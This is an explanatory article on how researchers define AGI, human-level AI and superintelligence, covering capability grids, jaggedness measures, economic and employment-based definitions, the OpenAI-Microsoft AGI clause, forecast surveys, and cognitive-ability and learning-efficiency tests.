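# Does human-level AI count as AGI, and is there a limit to intelligence above the human level?

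## What do "human-level AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle a broad range of tasks, as people can, rather than just one, such as playing chess. Researchers agree on little else about the definition. "Human-level AI" usually means a system that performs about as well as people do, but the term doesn't specify which people or which tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a system that performs far better than humans in nearly all domains, so a program that is superhuman at only one game doesn't qualify.

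People disagree about what a system must do to count as AGI. Some would require it to do most human work, some to match the way people think and learn, and some to answer questions that no human has answered. People also disagree about whether intelligence can grow far past the human level or has a ceiling, a level of performance that no system can exceed.

### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes him as describing systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested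 the same phrase as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. The book came out in 2007. Its definition required some self-understanding and self-control, skill at varied problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system had not known about at its creation, but made no comparison with the brain.

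The term "AGI" spread because some computer scientists thought their field had narrowed. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that people who wanted to get back to broadly capable, humanlike systems adopted it in reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone else. She points out that the supposedly narrow work on games later helped the whole field.

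Mitchell also describes how the common definitions of AGI gradually dropped physical tasks as machines kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then the ability to do roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Most current definitions still exclude physical tasks.

### Breadth and depth

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also titled *Position*, distinguishes generality from performance, since a system can have either without the other. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and performance is how high that standard is, measured against people. The grid shown here combines the two, leaving out the bottom row for tools that involve no AI.

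| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
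| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this cell is ASI) |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on a few. The right-hand column is a snapshot from three years ago.

People can agree about what the machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because their definitions of AGI may be two or three rows apart on the grid. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models then available were already AGIs, because they could discuss and attempt a wide range of things. Morris and colleagues place that view under Emerging. They place Legg's usage, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, under Competent. The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work,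 falls under Exceptional. METR reserves the word for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects.

The breadth axis is less well defined than the depth axis. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people also have gaps in their abilities. The top row has no upper bound, so a system slightly better than the best human would share a cell with one vastly better. The dispute about a limit to intelligence concerns differences within that cell.

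### Which humans?

Whether a chess program is at human level depends on which people it is compared with. A program that plays a decent casual game is above human level if the comparison is with the median adult, who may barely know the rules. Morris and colleagues would not accept that comparison, because their percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question. They would judge English writing, for instance, against people who are literate and fluent in English. The same chess program might be average among regular players, and it would be far worse than a grandmaster.

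The grid's labels differ even at the top of the human range. Deep Blue is in the Exceptional row, below Superhuman, even though it won its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, then world champion. The Superhuman row includes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and the chess engine Stockfish.

One can also compare a machine with a large organisation, which may be only slightly better than the best human at one task and far better at another. A team of all a country's grandmasters, given a week for each move, would play better chess than the best of them alone, though perhaps not by much, because chess is hard to divide among many people. Designing an airliner is too much for any individual, but an organisation can do it because the work divides well.

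Even within Google DeepMind, researchers differ on which people to compare AI with. The 2023 grid uses skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, arguing that real-world tasks draw on abilities that schooling and adulthood develop. The two samples would probably give similar results for everyday reading, but they would give different results for chess, surgery or tax law.

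Some critics think no choice of sample would make "human-level" work as a definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that there is no fixed human level. It adds that even a fixed sample would not give a standard of generality, because human competence is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in *Scientific American* and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She argues that abilities trade off against each other. Young children, in her example, plan badly for the long term partly because they learn quickly and flexibly.

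Naming the comparison group every time answers the complaint about variety. The complaint about generality is harder to dismiss. It is a reason not to treat the human level as a pure form of generality or a natural maximum. But researchers can still compare a system with a stated sample of people on a stated list of tasks, and the more careful definitions require nothing else.

### DeepMind's working definitions of AGI and ASI

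*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (June 2026, since revised), places AGI and superintelligence far apart. It defines an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with the Competent row of the 2023 grid. The match is a little loose because that row uses the median of skilled adults, which is well above the median of all people when a skill is rare.

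They define an ASI as an AI that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This is stricter than the top row of the grid, which only requires outperforming every individual. They judge a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size.

They illustrate the bar for ASI with a thought experiment. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 working years, an effort on the scale of a whole research field or a large corporation.

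The comparison is limited to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a standard relative to people would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any ASI by building one and handing it the problem. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

A system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, but did not exceed them, would fall in the wide gap between "median individual" and "better than a whole research field". Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably count as a form of superintelligence too. They allow for such borderline cases because they treat intelligence as a continuum, following the Legg-Hutter score, a formal average of performance over all computable tasks. As a result, their definitions can't be used to identify the day on which a particular system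 crossed the threshold.

### Jaggedness

These terms are harder to define because machines do not improve evenly across tasks. In a field experiment published in 2023 by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The researchers called this a "jagged technological frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes the experiment as its starting point. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence". O'Toole tentatively traces his phrase to the earlier expression in *Phrase* (2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

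Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure the unevenness. For each task they take the system's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the standard deviation *σ* of the human scores:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

The result is how many standard deviations the system is above or below people. They cap it at 3 in either direction so one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest.

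Their worked example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest with a maximum score of 15, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model scored 13.20, so *z* = 1.99, or roughly the top 3 per cent of people. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, people averaged 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8. The model scored 41 per cent, so *z* = −1.02, or around the bottom 16 per cent.

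The mean of the two values is 0.49, so this model was above human level on average, even though most people would have beaten it at the puzzles. The mathematics baseline consists of strong contestants, so the model's mathematics score would be even higher in a comparison with ordinary adults. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so the weakness at puzzles was gone within one model generation. Neither model is current, and two tasks are far too few to rank a system, but the example shows how an average can hide a weakness.

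For this reason, Morris and colleagues suggest thinking of AGI as a floor, the general level that a system reaches across its abilities, with some abilities well above it. That level can be hard to judge, because *A Definition of AGI* (2025) warns that strengths can hide deep weaknesses, as when a system looks up facts because it cannot retain them.

On this view, a machine may reach human level at different times for different abilities. It passes people at one task, perhaps decades later it passes them on average, and its weakest ability may catch up later still. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), saw something similar in the models of April 2025 and called it "Jagged AGI". The models were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable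 enough that people with expertise had to work out where they could be relied on.

Morris and colleagues expect the jaggedness to last, though they think a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its weaknesses.

### Where the two disputes meet

Ability can be thought of as a scale with the median person marked on it. Debates about AGI are about which point on the scale to call AGI, and debates about limits are about how far the scale extends. If the upper limit is far above the human level, a machine that reaches human level still has most of the scale ahead of it. If the limit is near, the best machines would be somewhat better than the best people, and would differ from them mainly in speed, cost and number.

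Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together, because faster computers speed up a program's thinking, engineers can copy a program with its memories intact, and the copies can share what they learn. But they also hold that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power might determine where progress stops. They base this judgement on the properties of digital machines, and no one has measured where the limit is. Even if progress levelled off, that wouldn't be enough to locate the limit, because progress can also stall when a training method stops producing gains or a budget runs out.

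Whether human-level AI counts as AGI doesn't determine whether intelligence has a limit above the human level, or vice versa. Someone who calls today's chatbots AGI can believe that machines will get only slightly better or much better, and so can someone who reserves the term for a machine that can explain quantum gravity.

A limit to intelligence not far above the human level could make a demanding definition impossible to meet. For example, if no possible system could do better than a large, well-organised group of experts, nothing would ever count as an ASI in the DeepMind report's sense. An AGI definition set at the level of the median human doesn't carry this risk, because half of all people already do better than that.

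## Is doing most paid human work enough to count as AGI?

Under the economic definition, a system is AGI if it can do a large enough share of paid human work, regardless of how the system works or whether it thinks as people do.

### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal at length. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers can track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Nilsson gave 22 examples from an American employment listing, including paralegal, financial examiner, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected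 colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied that people do all of them, so human-level AI must mean AI that can do them too.

Later in the article, Nilsson dropped any requirement that employers actually automate the jobs and asked only that machines be able to do them. *What is AGI?*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, explains that he did so partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. MIRI also suggests how to run the test. Testers would agree on a list of economically important jobs, write a vocational exam for each, and have the machine take them all. For a lorry driver's job, the machine would take the written and driving exams for an American commercial licence.

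MIRI concedes that probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams. Each exam requires only the skill of a competent worker, but passing all of them requires more breadth than any individual has. MIRI replies that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train itself for one job after another, if it had the kind of general intelligence the test is meant to detect.

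The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter requires systems to outperform people, not just do jobs acceptably as Nilsson required, but it doesn't specify whether that means average workers or the best ones. "Most" presumably means more than half, whereas Nilsson set the bar at around 80 per cent of jobs when an interviewer later asked him for dates. The charter also replaced a list of named jobs with "economically valuable work", a quantity that someone would have to measure.

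### Why define AGI by work?

Much of the interest in AGI concerns its consequences, and people would feel many of them through paid work. If machines can do most jobs, wages, profits and tax revenues could all change, whether or not the machines understand anything.

The definition also avoids relying on a single task as a sign of general intelligence. MIRI recalls that the statistician I. J. Good treated grandmaster-level chess as such a sign as late as 1976. A driverless car might have seemed just as convincing to a researcher in the 1960s, but Google's engineers built one with the help of shortcuts, such as mapping almost every road in advance. It is much harder to rely on shortcuts across thousands of different jobs.

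Employers already judge whether someone does a job well, so testers wouldn't have to invent a measure of intelligence. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026) adds that developers mainly want systems that do useful work, while systems pass the Turing test by fooling a judge. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, and Ng suspects that this mattered more than intelligence.

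These two advantages conflict. The consequences of AGI would be easiest to observe after companies had reorganised around it, which is too late to serve as a warning. An exam taken beforehand can provide that warning, but its accuracy depends on how closely it resembles the job.

The employment test also measures only how far AI replaces workers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) cites Nilsson's own contrast between human-level AI and "weak AI", which aims to build machines that help people. An AI that doubled every worker's output without replacing anyone would score zero on the test, though it would change the economy far more than an AI that fully replaced a few small occupations.

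### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make AGI a term in a contract. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starting in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison points out that companies signing such an agreement need a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter.

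In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. According to The Decoder's account of that report, the contract kept a version of the wording in OpenAI's charter but added that OpenAI's systems would count as AGI only when they could generate the maximum profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

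Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but it also depends on prices, costs and competition. Two companies with equally capable systems might undercut each other until neither earned much. A company with a monopoly on a narrow product could make $100 billion without anything resembling AGI. Lawyers could also have disputed the meaning of "could generate". METR lists another financial definition, world economic growth of 10 per cent a year, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested. One company's market power could hardly produce that much growth, but growth figures would appear even later than profits.

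Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would prematurely declare a high-performing model to be AGI, which would end or change Microsoft's rights. Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 regardless, so less depended on a declaration than before. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply.

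The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. The statement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* described the phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. Both are probably right, at least about the payments, because these now depend on a date and a cap. The day before the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeated in *Our principles* the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity,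 but he did not define AGI.

The clause failed as a contract term, but that doesn't show the definition is useless for research. Researchers can tolerate a wide grey area between "not AGI" and "AGI". The two companies had billions of dollars at stake and opposite interests in where the line fell within that area, and they eventually replaced most of the terms that depended on that line with fixed dates.

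### The combustion engine

*AGI Defined*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, objects that OpenAI's definition would have described the internal combustion engine if it had been written in the early 1900s, when agriculture accounted for 70 per cent of the world's work. Engine-powered tractors and threshing machines outperform people at farm work, which was then most economically valuable work. Nobody thinks the engine was AGI, so the definition must be too loose.

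This overstates what engines did historically. They took over the pulling, lifting and turning on a farm, but people still pruned the trees, nursed sick animals and decided when to sow. Farm work was also poorly paid, so 70 per cent of the work may have been a much smaller share of the value. And a tractor needs a driver, so it does not meet the charter's requirement that systems be highly autonomous.

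But the objection still holds if we imagine better machines. In an economy where farm work made up 70 per cent of all work, by hours and by value, driverless tractors, robotic milkers and automatic harvesters could run every farm without help. These machines would be highly autonomous and would outperform people at most of the work in that economy, but none of them could keep a shop's accounts or learn to. The charter's definition would still count them as AGI, because it does not require a system to be general, even though "general" is part of the term it defines.

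Nilsson argued against using special-purpose machines to automate human work. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) quotes his argument and illustrates the difference with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into healthcare or a call centre, which the paper likens to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

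Ng proposes a test of that requirement. A judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely at a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine gets the task only when the test begins, and passes if it works as well as a skilled human. Developers therefore can't tune a system for the job, and the driverless tractor would fail. One success would still be weak evidence of generality, since the judge might happen to choose a job that suits the machine. A convincing result would need many judges and many unrelated jobs.

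Another difficulty is that automation changes which jobs people hold. As machines took over farm work, people moved into other jobs, and today's "economically valuable work" is largely work those machines can't do. If the definition always refers to the jobs people currently hold, machines could take over one occupation after another and never reach "most", because automated work would drop off the list and work that machines do badly would replace it. Fixing the list at a date, say the jobs of 2026, would solve this, much as the DeepMind definition of superintelligence fixes the experts' technology at 2010.

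If that remedy is applied and a single system must learn its jobs as a worker would, doing most paid work is good evidence of AGI. It would be odd to deny that a machine able to learn most of the occupations in an economy is broadly capable. But failing to do most paid work isn't good evidence against AGI, because a system might learn and reason as well as any person and still fail because it has no hands or because the law reserves certain jobs for people.

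### What counts as "most"?

Someone applying the definition also has to decide how to add up different kinds of work. For example, an economy might have 100 workers who all work the same hours.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Kind of work | Does AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker | 50 | $20 | Physical | No |
| Clerk | 20 | $20 | Desk | Yes |
| Manager | 15 | $100 | Desk | No |
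| Programmer | 10 | $60 | Desk | Yes |
| Translator | 5 | $40 | Desk | Yes |

The share of work at which AI outperforms people depends on the method of counting.

| Counted by | All work | Desk work only |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Hours | 35 of 100 (35%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Wages | $1,200 of $3,700 (32%) | $1,200 of $2,700 (44%) |

If "most" means more than half, whether this AI counts as AGI depends on how we measure work, even though its abilities are the same in all six cells. It passes by number of occupations but not by hours or wages. If we leave out physical work, it also passes by hours, because half the workforce drops out of the calculation. It still fails by wages, because the managers earn more than all the clerks, programmers and translators together.

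OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable" suggests measuring work by wages, but the AI itself can change wages. If it becomes so cheap that programmers can charge only $20 an hour, the AI's share of all wages falls from 32 to 24 per cent, even though it is as good at programming as before. Anyone who measures work by wages should therefore use wages from before the AI arrived.

METR's definition covers only non-physical work. At least eight of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs are mainly manual, so a definition like METR's would exclude more than a third of his list. Excluding manual work is reasonable if the aim is to measure thinking, but it makes less sense if the aim is to track economic consequences, which was one of the main reasons for defining AGI by work.

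The answer also depends on whether we count tasks or whole jobs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) used a version of O\*NET, the standard American database of work, that contained 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks, or about 18 tasks per occupation. If every occupation had 18 tasks and an AI could do 17 of them, it could do 94 per cent of all tasks but no whole job.

### What AI can do, and what happens to jobs

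Figures about AI and work often measure whether AI could help with a task, which is much easier than outperforming a person at it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, to identify tasks in the O\*NET database where a language model could save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time. GPT-4 selected 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, or 62.6 per cent. But a worker who saves 10 per cent of the time on a task still spends the other 90 per cent on it. The count also gives a rare task the same weight as one that fills a worker's day, and it relies on GPT-4's estimates of what language models can do.

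The researchers used this screening only to decide which tasks to study. They then prepared six examples of each of 11,536 tasks, for a total of 69,216, and recruited workers to evaluate them in several waves. Workers could reject an example as unrealistic or unrepresentative of the task. This evaluation is much closer to the employment test, because people who know the work judge specific cases of it.

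Even so, AI could score highly on such a survey and still be unable to do "most work". The surveyed tasks make up about 61 per cent of the database, and the screening was meant to remove tasks with little potential for language models, such as mainly physical ones. AI that failed at everything outside the survey would have to succeed at more than 81 per cent of the surveyed tasks to do half of all tasks in the database.

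Estimates of AI's potential based on job advertisements are similar. Indeed Hiring Lab's *AI at Work Report 2025* (2025) estimated that generative AI could "highly" transform 26 per cent of the jobs posted on the site in the previous year, and that a further 54 per cent were likely to change moderately. It expected AI to do much of the routine work for nearly half the skills in a typical American posting, with human oversight still critical. By these estimates, AI would change most jobs but take over far fewer. Indeed Hiring Lab adds that the outcome depends on how quickly businesses adopt the technology and how well workers retrain.

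People may keep doing paid work that AI could do, even in the long run. An employer might automate only part of a job because eliminating the system's last few mistakes would cost more than paying people to do the remaining work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* studies this choice for computer vision tasks, using workers' estimates of how accurate a system would have to be. METR says that the effect of AGI on wages and employment is contested, and that it depends on regulation and the speed of adoption as well as on what AI can do.

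People could keep working even alongside machines that were better at everything. Foresight Institute bases this claim on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or clean four rooms, while a person can write one report or clean two rooms. Cleaning two rooms takes the machine half an hour, in which it could have written ten reports. The same work takes the person an hour, in which they could have written only one. The pair therefore produce more if the person cleans and the machine writes, although the machine is faster at both.

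The argument guarantees people useful work only while machine time is scarce, and it doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. If companies can add machines cheaply, nobody will pay a cleaner more than a machine would cost to clean the same rooms. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Foresight Institute, takes seriously the possibility that machines will do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on.

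So employment figures alone can't show whether AGI has arrived. A recession can destroy jobs even if AI plays no part, and companies can keep people on long after a machine could replace them. Employment and output figures are good evidence of AI's effect on the economy, but researchers have to examine what work AI can do to find out whether it meets Nilsson's test.

### How wording changes the forecasts

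Forecasts of AGI vary by decades, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the largest survey of researchers, uses an economic definition, though it avoids the term "AGI". Under this definition, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

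*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the next survey in the series, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel a different question.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
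| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Same as above | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that outperforms workers at every task can also do every occupation. The second milestone should come no later than the first, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. In the 2022 survey, the gap was more than a century.

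*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when occupations would become fully *automatable*, which is a question about capability. Deployment explains the gap only if many respondents overlooked that wording. Perhaps "occupation" made them think of jobs that seem very hard to automate, while "task" made them think of the narrow problems on which researchers test AI. Whatever the reason, the gap reflects how people respond to questions about AI, which makes both dates less trustworthy.

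The forecast dates also changed a lot between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, moving 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The superforecasters' median date for AGI is 2047, the same as the AI researchers' date for all tasks, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet because it excludes physical work, but harder because it requires AI to beat very good professionals. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date of 2050 therefore corresponds to roughly a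 40 per cent chance of AGI by then, half of 80 per cent, with even odds some years later. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give earlier dates. Their central estimates fall in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Before comparing such a date with 2047 or 2116, a reader has to check which tasks it covers, whether it includes physical work, and whether machines must be cheaper than people as well as better.

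Some forecasters avoid the problem by predicting something narrower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is also an economic test, because it compares what the AI and the engineers are worth to an employer. But it covers only one occupation at one company, so an AI could pass it and still be far from doing most paid work.

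## Is matching human thinking and learning a better test?

Some researchers test thinking and learning directly, because a machine that reasons and learns as well as any person could still fail an economic test. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors measure a range of mental abilities and compare the results with an educated adult's. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills.

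### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and 32 co-authors in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This definition combines breadth (versatility) and depth (proficiency), the two axes of Google DeepMind's grid. It leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge.

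Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Over more than a century, psychologists gave people many kinds of test and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. In the theory, each group measures a shared ability, such as working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these abilities to AI and scored each out of 10, and an AI with a total score of 100 would count as AGI.

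| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
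| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
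| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, while GPT-5 scored zero on only one, storing long-term memories. If someone showed GPT-5 a film one weekend, it couldn't recall the plot the next. GPT-5 also scored zero on parts of other abilities. It got none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts, none of the 2 for visual reasoning, and none on seven of the ten speed tests.

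Developers can partly make up for the missing memory by putting everything relevant into the context window, the text a model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one uses a lot of computing power, and expect it to fail on tasks that require experience built up over days or weeks.

The website of *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have replaced. Anyone can grade a newer model because the definition consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may disagree. The 57 per cent is a 2025 model's score, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the current distance to AGI.

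### Can strong abilities make up for weak ones?

The equal weights don't come from the theory. They make reaction time and similar speed tests count as much as reasoning. If only knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning counted, GPT-5 would score 36 points out of 40, or 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They point out that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have crippling amnesia.

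Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking a simple average, because it lets a strength cancel out a weakness. He uses a family of averages that depends on a number *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the separate abilities. When *p* = 1, the result is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores pull it down more. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the result is 50 at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean of 30 as *p* approaches 0, and is 18 at *p* = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent.

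These figures depend partly on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one-millionth. A larger replacement would raise GPT-5's score. He also notes that 24 per cent is close to the 18 per cent that the best version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. But the two percentages measure different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

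A more basic problem is that intelligence tests for adults measure how people differ, so they rarely test abilities that all healthy adults share, such as knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. A machine could lack one of these abilities and do well on everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues do test some of them, for instance by asking whether the events in a video are physically possible, but no theory built on differences between people can guarantee a complete list of human abilities.

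### Chollet's ratio

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can build it in by hand or buy it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his measure is:

*I* = average over tasks of [*w* × *G* / (*P* + *E*)]

*G* is the generalisation difficulty, how far the task goes beyond what the training examples show. *P* is priors, the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts, and *E* is experience, the relevant information it gets from practice. The weight *w* reflects how much the evaluator values the task and the level of skill required. Chollet measures *G*, *P* and *E* relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. His full formula also averages over different possible courses of training.

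Suppose systems A and B reach the same skill at a new card game for which *G* = 0.6. System A starts with *P* = 0.1 and needs *E* = 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. System B has more built-in knowledge (*P* = 0.3) and needs much more practice (*E* = 0.9), so its ratio is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. They play equally well, but by Chollet's measure A is four times as intelligent as B on this task. He also believes this kind of efficiency has an upper bound.

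In Chollet's view, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics show little about its intelligence unless we know how much mathematics it trained on. A bright ten-year-old would do badly on Hendrycks's knowledge questions but might do very well on Chollet's measure.

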